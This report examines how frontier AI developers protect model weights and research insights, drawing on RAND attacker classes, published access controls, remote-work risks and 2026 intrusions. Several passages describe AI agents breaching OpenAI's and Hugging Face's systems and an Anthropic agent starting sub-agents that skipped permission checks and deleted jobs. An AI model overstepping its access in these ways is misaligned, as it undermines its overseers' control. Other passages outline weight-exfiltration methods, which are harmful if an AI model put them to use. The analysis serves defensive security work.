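# How AI developers' security depends on where and how their research staff work

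## What AI developers protect, and why the place of work matters

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Like other firms with valuable trade secrets, they have to keep those secrets from rivals while letting their own staff use them every day. This is harder than usual in AI research because researchers come from a culture of open discussion and can work in homes, shared offices and conference halls. The likely thieves also include foreign intelligence services, which have capabilities that no commercial rival has. How well a developer keeps its secrets therefore depends in part on how it hires its research staff and where it lets them work.

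Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examined how an attacker could steal a trained model. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same framework to the know-how behind the models.

### Weights, insights and the training cluster

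Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running the finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or part of one). That gap makes weights worth stealing, since a thief who copies them avoids both the training cost and the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer can no longer monitor how anyone uses the stolen model, and that a little further training removes any refusals it had learned.

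The size of a leading model's weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so copying them in bulk takes time and creates activity that monitoring software can detect. Few jobs require reading the whole file, so a developer can keep the weights on a small number of guarded servers and let staff use the model through an interface without ever holding a copy. Two capable models had leaked by 2024, Meta's Llama and a model called Miqu from the French company Mistral, but by Nevo's account both companies had been handing out copies fairly freely. Those leaks are therefore weak evidence of how hard guarded weights are to steal.

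Algorithmic insights are harder to define precisely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as the transformer, the network design used in most language models. Others are applied after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. Still others make a finished model cheaper or better to run.

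Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). Developers also increased the computing power of their largest training runs about fivefold a year, so the combined gain exceeded tenfold a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Many of these techniques are cheap to use, so a small group that obtained one could apply it to a model that anyone can download.

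Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, though newer models will overtake it. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. For example, a rival that learned how to do reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it could have made each of its own models much more useful.

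Insights are hard to secure because they can exist in several forms at once. A training recipe can be in code, an internal document, a chat thread and the memories of five people. An insight can also be important without being large. Nobody memorises a complete training pipeline, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but participants in RAND's 2025 workshop pointed out that an idea as consequential as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. The number of people who need an insight also matters, because both the researchers who found a technique and the engineers who put it into practice have to know it.

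The training cluster consists of the linked computers on which a developer trains its models, together with the software that runs them. It matters because it produces the models' weights and runs research code, so a person with broad access to it may be able to reach both. It was also poorly secured as of 2024, when Nevo described machine-learning infrastructure to Rodriguez and Harris as "shockingly insecure". Outside reviewers seldom audit the low-level software on graphics processors, and training tools depend on long chains of third-party code. Some of those tools carry a warning in their own documentation against use in secure environments. Researchers still need to connect to the cluster from wherever they work, because they run their experiments on it.

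### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who harms the developer, on purpose or unwittingly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class an employee who gives a document to an outsider as acting without authorisation, even if the employee was authorised to open it.

Malicious insiders may want to make money, give their own company a head start, take revenge or advance a cause. A foreign intelligence service may also have trained them for the job before they applied, a method that RAND calls candidate placement. Careless insiders intend no harm, but they might keep a spare copy of some code on a home computer or say too much over dinner at a conference. Intelligence officers use a technique called elicitation, in which they steer a friendly technical conversation towards what they want to know, and the employee may never notice.

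A coerced insider acts under threat, which can be physical, legal or financial and can extend to relatives. Often the adversary creates the leverage by persuading someone to do a small favour that seems harmless, then telling them it was a serious offence and threatening to expose them unless they keep doing favours.

In the remaining case, an outsider takes over an employee's account, perhaps with a stolen password. The attacker is not strictly an insider, but the developer's systems register a valid login from a known member of staff. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

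These cases need different remedies. Background checks might catch a planted candidate but won't stop an honest engineer from falling for a fake login page. Training helps careless staff but only makes malicious staff better informed. When people leave the company, the developer can close their accounts and collect their laptops but cannot take back what they know.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have full access to the weights, even when each of them is trustworthy. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chief executive who finds 50 employees and is 98% sure of each one's honesty. If all 50 could copy the weights, the chance that none of them would is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The size of the risk depends heavily on the 98%, which is an invented figure. At 99.9% per person, the chance of a leak drops to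 about 5%. The calculation also assumes that each person's decision is independent of everyone else's.

### Four ways in which place matters

A laptop is usually less physically secure in a researcher's home than in a corporate office, which has guards and locked doors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list burglary, theft in public places and tampering in hotel rooms among the ways to get at a laptop away from the office. They add that border officials often open travellers' devices under the pretext of a security check. For $180, anyone can buy a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into, though Nevo knew of no reported case of its use.

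Where staff work also affects how attackers can reach the developer's systems. In the standard attack, a message or website runs hostile code on an employee's computer, and the attacker then moves from that computer to the company's servers, finds the weights and copies them out. This can happen to someone at headquarters, but remote access adds a route in from outside and brings the work closer to equipment the developer does not control. RAND gives the example of LastPass, the password manager company. Its attackers started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the software's maker had issued a fix. It is also harder for remote staff to check with a colleague whether an odd email is genuine.

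People nearby may also see or overhear sensitive work. A glimpse of a screen may reveal an insight, though not terabytes of weights. In 2016, security testers working with permission tried to obtain sensitive information by looking around at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rightly cite these trials as evidence of the danger of shoulder surfing, but the trials took place at companies, and an ordinary open-plan office is not obviously safer from shoulder surfing than a spare bedroom with the door shut.

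Finally, a person's location determines who can approach, pressure or legally compel them. Conferences and receptions bring researchers within reach of strangers with a plausible reason to ask technical questions. A government can use more direct means on anyone in its territory. Nevo described a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report the software flaws they discover to the state, with severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. The rule does not concern AI secrets as such, but it shows how a location can create a duty that no employment contract overrides. RAND adds that a developer will have a much harder time protecting its weights in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

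Weights and insights are not equally exposed to these threats. Most of the danger to weights comes through the researcher's device and network connection. Engineering can make the researcher's location matter less, because the weights stay on the server wherever the researcher works. Coercion is still a risk, since a frightened engineer can misuse even a secure connection. For insights, the risk of being watched, overheard or approached matters just as much as the device and network, and software can only partly protect conversations.

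### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much a developer should worry about this depends on who is trying to steal its secrets. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Its figures for each class are rough upper bounds, and from OC2 upwards the attacker also has tools and infrastructure built beforehand.

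| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | SL3, ISL3 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4, ISL4 |
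| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5, ISL5 |

The budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, and another hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are for the few targets they care about most.

Insiders fit awkwardly into this table, because a disgruntled researcher has nothing like ten accomplices and $1 million. RAND places insiders in OC3 because they start with access that outsiders must work for, so both kinds of attacker get past the first line of defence, and because protecting against either costs about the same. This grouping is convenient for planning budgets, but an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with a state's resources and belongs in a higher category.

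The last column gives the matching defences, which are security levels SL1 to SL5 for weights and insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic insights. Each level describes a system that should stop the attacker class with the same number, but RAND is less confident at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system is only one that someone could plausibly claim thwarts most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. At SL2, the level of sound industry practice, developers already keep weights on servers and off laptops. The threat model doesn't include insiders until SL3, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

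The insight levels build on the weight levels, so a developer first needs a suitable SL and then adds measures for insights. It may reasonably aim higher for one than for the other, say SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The added measures rely heavily on compartments, which are sets of information open only to named people who need them. These measures barely affect daily work up to ISL2, and staff begin to notice them at ISL3. ISL4 limits remote work to approved fixed locations, and ISL5 forbids remote work on anything involving protected insights.

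### How RAND arrived at its judgements

Both reports rely mainly on expert opinion. For the weights report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats. The team listed 38 ways of stealing weights. It included a method if it had succeeded in a real attack, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that remain secret. Experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker.

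Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked on a smaller scale. They recruited 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature and sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They listed 44 attack routes, 38 of them from the weights report. Five of the six new routes involve people, watching or listening: former employees, elicitation, shoulder surfing, surveillance from outside a building and surveillance from inside it. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later.

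The catalogue of routes is the strongest part of this work because real incidents or laboratory demonstrations back most of its entries. The ratings are weaker. In the 2025 exercise, each expert answered yes or no on whether a route was feasible, and the team converted the pooled answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts said yes, not that the attack is likely. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments and contains no scores, so outsiders cannot check how close the votes were. The panel also included three specialists in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so it was better placed to judge threats than the effects of restrictions on research.

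Confidence should also fall as attackers get stronger. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of low-level attacks a year and understand them well, but there is "huge uncertainty" about what the strongest states can do. Some experts thought ordinary good practice would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would work. Nevo rejected the first view outright and considered the second somewhat overstated. Known cases probably understate the danger, because the most skilful operations are the least likely to come to light.

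The figures are also becoming outdated. The attacker classes date from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused them in July 2026, fourteen months after their workshop. The classes measure an attack by the human labour it takes. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups now use AI tools in cyber operations, so an attack that once needed ten professionals may need fewer, and the budgets in the table probably overstate what an attacker must spend today.

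There is even less evidence on place of work itself. Neither team compared leaks among remote staff with leaks among office staff. The point at which remote work becomes too risky is therefore a matter of professional judgement, and the experts disagreed about the value of physical protection. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against a state.

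## How a researcher reaches the model weights, and the controls on the way

Model weights can stay on the server wherever a researcher works, so their safety depends largely on the checks along the researcher's connection. Developers publish only outlines of these checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gives one of the fuller outlines, naming ten controls. Arranged in the order a researcher would probably meet them, they run from the laptop to the training cluster and back.

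A researcher might want to know how a trained model's answers change when one of its layers is removed. The experiment has to read the weights, but the researcher needs only the test scores, which are a few kilobytes of numbers. The controls have to let the researcher export the scores but not the weights.

### Signing in

The researcher opens a laptop, enters a password and touches a hardware key, a small device that uses a stored secret to answer a challenge from the login page. The key works only with the developer's real web address, so a fake login page may capture the password but can't get a usable response from the key. The protection is weaker after login, when the service gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass that keeps the researcher logged in. Malware on the laptop can copy that token or act while the researcher is logged in. Anthropic limits the time available for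 this by making holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. A hardware key works equally well in an office, a spare bedroom and a hotel, but it doesn't stop a researcher who means harm or who touches it under threat.

The developer's systems then check the laptop. At Anthropic, only approved managed devices may log in to systems that contain weights. The company configures and monitors these devices, can lock them, and lets them run only software it has approved in advance, a measure known as binary allowlisting. Requiring managed devices would probably have stopped the LastPass attackers, who started from an employee's personal computer.

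The device check is weaker against harmful code that arrives inside legitimate tools. One corrupted third-party package can reach many machines. Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes a 2026 attack of this kind, nicknamed Mini Shai-Hulud, that compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers got into a limited set of internal code repositories and stole a few credentials. OpenAI said investigators found no evidence of access to production systems or core intellectual property. Corrupted packages reach a laptop at headquarters as easily as one at home, so location matters at this step mainly because it affects the risk of device theft.

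The request must then come through an approved network. Anthropic's systems reject operations on sensitive resources from anywhere else, so a stolen session token is useless on the attacker's own computer. An attacker who controls the researcher's laptop can still get through by sending commands from it.

An approved network location can cover researchers in many physical places. Remote staff usually connect to a company gateway that forwards their traffic, so their requests reach the servers from the same approved address wherever they are. A developer could instead accept requests for weights only from its office networks, which would be the natural way to enforce a ban on remote access. Anthropic does not disclose which locations it approves.

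### Getting permission to read the weights

Signing in proves a researcher's identity but need not give access to any weights. Under just-in-time access, the researcher requests permission for a single task, and that permission soon expires. In October 2024, Anthropic described a version of this on the page that tracks its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would respond to a hardware-key prompt, state a justification and get a colleague's approval, then receive temporary access with only the permissions the task needs.

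A researcher might need the weights for only two hours a week. With a standing permission, an attacker who takes over the researcher's account can reach the weights at any time. With a temporary permission, the account has access for about 1% of the week. The attacker can still wait for those two hours or submit a request in the researcher's name, and an insider who seems honest can request access directly. The benefit and limits of temporary permissions are the same wherever the researcher works.

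Two-party authorisation makes a false request harder because a colleague must approve it, so one stolen account or one dishonest engineer should not be enough. How much it helps depends on how many people can make and approve requests. To illustrate, suppose that each authorised person has a 0.1% chance of coming under an attacker's control in a given year, and that these risks are independent, as in the earlier example of the chief executive with 50 employees. Among n people, the chance that the attacker controls at least one is 1 − 0.999^n, and the chance of at least two is 1 − 0.999^n − n × 0.001 × 0.999^(n−1).

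| Authorised people (illustrative) | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |

Two-party authorisation means that an attacker needs two people instead of one. In the group of 1,000, the second approval slows down everyone's work and cuts the risk only from 63% to 26%. In the group of 50, it cuts the risk by a factor of about 40. The rule therefore gives much more protection in a company where few people can approve a request than in one where any employee can approve any other's.

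A developer that cannot reduce the number of researchers can still reduce the number of approvers. If 1,000 researchers can make requests but only ten other people can approve them, the chance that the attacker controls at least one person in each group is about 0.6%.

These figures are too low if people's chances of being compromised are linked, as they usually are. In the simplest case, an attacker who controls one account sends a plausible request, and a busy colleague approves it in good faith. If approvers let through one false request in ten, a single attempt puts the yearly risk for the group of 50 at about 0.5%, four times the figure in the table. The attacker can also try several approvers. A flaw in the sign-in system may expose many accounts at once, and an intelligence service that has recruited one member of a team can use that person to approach the others. An administrator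 who can edit the approval rules may not need an approver.

Location has a modest effect on approvals. An approver can grant a request from anywhere, but one who sits next to the researcher can ask what it is for. A remote approver has to call to find out, and may not bother.

### Running the job and getting the results out

Once the researcher has permission, the cluster starts the job, which loads the weights into the memory of the graphics processors, runs the tests and records the scores. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that work without direct access to weights, and its February 2026 list adds two barriers around the job. Network segmentation separates the more sensitive environments from the less sensitive ones, so that a break-in at one does not give access to the others. Storage rules prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud locations outside the company's security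 perimeter.

These barriers stop accidental copies and crude thefts, but they are less effective against a job that contains hidden instructions. The job must read the weights to do its legitimate work, and the researcher wrote its code, so the researcher could have it hide pieces of the weights in its results. A second engineer who reviews the code may notice, although experimental code is often long, messy and discarded within a week. The job runs in the data centre, so the researcher's location makes no difference to this risk.

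The job may also be written by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. Agents now do much of this work at the leading developers. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own research infrastructure and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* attributes the break-in to a chain of weaknesses that included previously unknown software flaws and credentials leaked online. No employee had to be malicious or careless at the keyboard. Hardware keys and device checks are designed for people, so they do little to stop a program that is already running inside the cluster.

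The scores then have to leave the protected system. An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, and it relies on scores being much smaller than weights. For example, copying 1 terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower rate still carries about 125,000 characters of plain text a second, far more than anyone can read.

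The limit slows theft but does not make it impossible. RAND assumes that a state-sponsored group may spend a year on one operation, so such a group could wait 93 days, and the defenders have to notice the leak before then. A thief could cut the 93 days to about 23 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. The cap has to apply to the protected system as a whole, because if every user had a separate allowance of 1 megabit per second, ten compromised accounts could copy the full terabyte in about nine days. Developers also need fast links to move weights between their own data centres, and an attacker will look for a way to use those links.

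The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. A 10-kilobyte description of a technique is 80,000 bits, which takes under a tenth of a second to send at the slower rate. No practical cap could block it without also blocking the researcher's legitimate scores, which are about the same size.

A cap on outbound data at the edge of the cluster applies equally to staff at home and in the office, although an isolated facility can go further and cap the link physically. A developer can also restrict where data may go. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can go only to destinations the company allows.

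Finally, logs record each step, including the login, the device, the approval, the files that the job read and the amount of data transferred out. Anthropic gathers these records centrally and runs automated searches for unusual patterns. Logs rarely stop a fast theft, but they may expose a slow one and can show afterwards what happened. Location has a small effect on their usefulness, because a login from an unexpected country is a useful warning if staff seldom travel but is frequently a false alarm if they travel often.

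A log is useful only for the activity it covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, describes a case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agent's work. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the skipped checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

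In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another gap. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks, and that for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but that speed is less reassuring than it looks because the company did not find the problem itself.

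### What developers promise and what they report

Anthropic's documents describe planned controls, current controls and completed changes. Its October 2024 text on temporary access and multi-party approval was expressly non-binding, although the company said many of the measures were already in place. The February 2026 list describes the ten controls as parts of a working programme. The August 2026 post reports that a company-wide effort begun in April had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams met their targets by early summer. Anthropic did not say how many accounts still have standing access. An outsider would need that number to do a calculation like the one for 50 and 1,000 people.

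Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the stronger of the two sets of safeguards it applies to current models, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it is meant to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In the February 2026 report, it defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access to them. An ordinary researcher who is allowed to submit a just-in-time request fits that definition.

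Anthropic therefore does not claim to be secure against the people whom two-party authorisation most directly constrains. The control may still stop many of them, but RAND includes insiders in its threat model starting at SL3, and Anthropic's stated standard falls short of that level in this respect. The standard also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic says defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

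*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. In February it had already withheld part of its description of two-party authorisation for reasons of public safety. Anthropic has a fair case for not publishing a list of weak points, but without the caveats readers cannot tell a control that covers every path to the weights from one with large exceptions.

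OpenAI described comparable controls in June 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held research models' weights, and its research network let traffic out only to approved destinations. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company committed to stronger security for models that cross its "High" capability threshold. A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV later reported that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, according to three people familiar with its practices. Staff often modified those tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes. OpenAI says that it now reviews the tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the investigation's sources. It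 also uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions, which could help it find forgotten standing access.

The other three developers have published less about staff access. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are tied to future capabilities and do not show which controls are running now. In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to restricting access to any model it rates as high risk to a core research team and to protecting the model against hacking and theft. xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it did not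 list the mechanisms that would let a reader judge that claim.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combined developers' published frameworks, risk reports and relevant laws into a model of a generic developer, then checked whether each control had a named person or body in charge and a way to detect failure. The public documents were fairly detailed about access controls, isolated test environments and monitoring, but they did not specify who writes the access policy that those controls enforce.

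This matters because a two-party rule is only as strict as the list of people and actions it covers. If managers add one reasonable exception a month, each may pass review while the policy as a whole becomes loose. Carlucci and colleagues note that developers may have such owners internally without disclosing them, so their result concerns what outsiders can verify and is not evidence that nobody is in charge.

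Government standards could fill part of this gap. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent) made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether those standards will cover staff access to weights. They could require two-party authorisation and a count of standing permissions, or deal mainly with safety teams and reporting lines.

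### Two intrusions that avoided the guarded path

Two security companies tested developers' defences in 2026 and got into their systems without using the path to the weights. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), three researchers at the start-up Hacktron, describe how they took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July. They combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a fault in the company's sign-in system. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code, and the researchers used that connection to reach OpenAI's main shared repository, which holds most of its code.

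They submitted one harmless proposed change as proof and stopped. The work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500.

*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the researchers did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go. They believed that connected services could also have given them access to email and to Slack, the workplace messaging system. OpenAI told Reuters that the shared repository does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. The intrusion is therefore good evidence that an outsider could get into internal code through an employee's account, but it does not show whether the controls on weights are effective.

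It also shows why access controls need to cover more than the person and the laptop. The researchers did not need to break into an employee's computer, because the coding agent was already connected to the repository. That connection gave standing permission to whoever controlled the account. Any employee who logged in to the forum was exposed, whether at headquarters or at home. A single fault put many accounts at risk together, and the calculation for two-party authorisation leaves out this kind of shared risk.

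The second company, Cathedral Systems, got into Anthropic's business systems in the autumn. Its human researchers tried for a few days to break in directly and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours, as TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, which summarised an account in *The Washington Post*.

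Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, as well as contact details for some customers and partners, but no source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps.

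The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral also sells cyber services to the US government, which gives it a commercial interest in an alarming result. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

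Anthropic's statement about weights does not rule out the exposure of other sensitive information, because staff discussions of advanced models can contain algorithmic insights. OpenAI had a similar exposure earlier, in 2023, when an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4, according to NDTV. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

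## Working from home, on the road and in shared spaces

Research staff at the leading developers can usually work away from the office for part of the week. Anthropic expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, though its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Life Sciences* (2026) says some roles may need more. In April, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* (2026) appeared on a job site with the label "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)". Pretraining is the long first stage of training a model, so whoever took the job would probably work with insights that rivals badly want.

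OpenAI's job posting for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* requires three days a week in its San Francisco office. Its posting for *Researcher, Alignment Science* has the same requirement but allows for "exceptional remote candidates". That job includes training models and adding successful techniques to the ones OpenAI deploys. Fortune reported that most staff at Google and Meta also have to come in three days a week, and that X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, requires five. The rules at Google, Meta and X are company-wide, and individual research teams may have stricter ones.

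No developer appears to have publicly given security as its reason for wanting staff in the office. The Anthropic and OpenAI advertisements give no reason. When some Google teams asked remote employees who live near an office to come in three days a week, a spokesperson cited the value of working together in person, according to Process Excellence Network's *Google cracks down on remote work to enhance innovation & problem-solving*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called permanent full remote work one of the tech industry's worst mistakes, but the remark quoted in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *QOTD by Sam Altman on remote working*, does not mention security.

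Attendance rules would be a poor security measure, because they set a minimum number of office days but don't restrict where staff work on the others. A researcher could meet OpenAI's rule and still work from a café every Thursday and Friday. Google comes closer to regulating where staff work, with a separate "work from anywhere" allowance that they must take in whole weeks. Tech.co's *Google Follows Microsoft with Harsher Remote Work Restrictions* quotes a Google vice president saying that the allowance dates from the pandemic and was never a substitute for ordinary days working from home.

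### What changes outside the office

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distributed work among their main findings on how insights leak. AI research now takes place in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, and on the road, where physical security is weaker than in a controlled building. They link distributed work in particular to attacks through shoulder surfing, physical access to devices in other locations, and the removal of devices or storage media.

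None of these routes gives an attacker direct access to the weights if the developer keeps them on servers. An attacker outside the office can get credentials, which may then give access to the weights, or can pick up insights directly. The table lists a control for each risk and the RAND insight level whose benchmark adds that control.

| Risk away from the office | What it directly exposes | Main control | Level |
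|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer with out-of-date software | Credentials, and any insight opened on it | Ban on personal devices for AI research | ISL3 |
| Home, hotel or conference network | Mainly credentials | Encrypted connections and filtering of known malicious addresses | ISL2 |
| Family, housemates and visitors | Insights, and any session left open | Clear-desk rule, extended to the home | ISL3 |
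| Stolen laptop | Insights stored on it | Full-disk encryption and remote locking | ISL2 |
| Laptop that someone tampers with and puts back | Credentials, then anything typed or displayed | Hardened ports and periodic deep inspections | ISL3 |
| Screen in view of strangers | Insights | Privacy filter | ISL4 |
| Call within earshot | Insights | Remote work only from approved fixed locations | ISL4 |

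A typical home has devices that nobody has updated for years, such as a router, a television and perhaps a games computer. The risk depends on which machine the researcher uses for work. On a personal computer, a flaw in any program can give an attacker everything the researcher types or opens. If the researcher uses only a managed laptop, an attacker who controls the router can see which addresses the laptop contacts, probe it for weaknesses and try to divert the researcher to a fake login page, but can't read properly encrypted traffic. A hardware key makes the fake page much less useful to the attacker.

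Hotel and conference networks pose the same technical problem, but the attacker can plan ahead. A large machine-learning conference puts hundreds of worthwhile targets in one building on known dates, and anyone can set up a wireless network with a plausible name. The usual danger is a sign-in page that asks for a company password or prompts the user to install software. Allowlisting on a managed laptop blocks the installation, and connecting through a phone avoids the local network.

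Most of the risk from family members and visitors is accidental, since they are rarely spies. A child might click on something in an open session, which screen locks prevent. A partner might also repeat a researcher's interesting remark at work, and no technical control can stop that. Such a leak can be serious in San Francisco, where a researcher may well share a flat with someone who works for a rival.

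Laptop theft and tampering call for different controls. The owner of a stolen laptop usually notices within hours, and full-disk encryption limits the loss to the hardware if the laptop was locked or switched off. A thief who snatches it from a café table while the researcher is typing gets an open session, so the company has to be able to lock the laptop remotely and cancel its access quickly.

Tampering is worse because the owner may never notice. Someone who enters a hotel room while the researcher is at dinner can attach or install something that records keystrokes, then leave the laptop where it was. Disk encryption does little against this, because the implant can record the password when the researcher returns and types it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add hardened ports and periodic deep inspections of the most sensitive devices at ISL3, and regular replacement of hardware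 at ISL4. Researchers can also reduce the risk by taking the laptop with them when they leave the room.

A visible screen puts research insights at risk, but almost never model weights. A screen full of code holds roughly 4,000 characters, which is enough for the core of a new training method, and a phone can photograph it in a second. Displaying 1 terabyte of weights as text would take at least 250 million such screens. A privacy filter, a plastic sheet that darkens the display when seen from the side, blocks the view of someone in the next seat but not of someone standing directly behind.

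Calls are harder to protect, because encryption secures a call only between the two devices and people nearby can still overhear it. With headphones, only the researcher's side can be overheard. The ISL4 rule of working only from approved fixed locations addresses this better than any software, because a company could check once that a particular spare room has a lock and thick enough walls, which it can't do for a café or an airport lounge.

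Spending more days in the office reduces some of these risks more than others. A researcher who cuts home working from four days a week to two roughly halves the calls that a housemate could overhear. The same change does much less about malware or tampering, because the researcher can bring a laptop compromised at home into the office the next day. Attendance rules are therefore better at preventing leaks of research insights through conversations and screens than at protecting against compromised devices that could give an attacker access to model weights.

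### The LastPass breach of 2022

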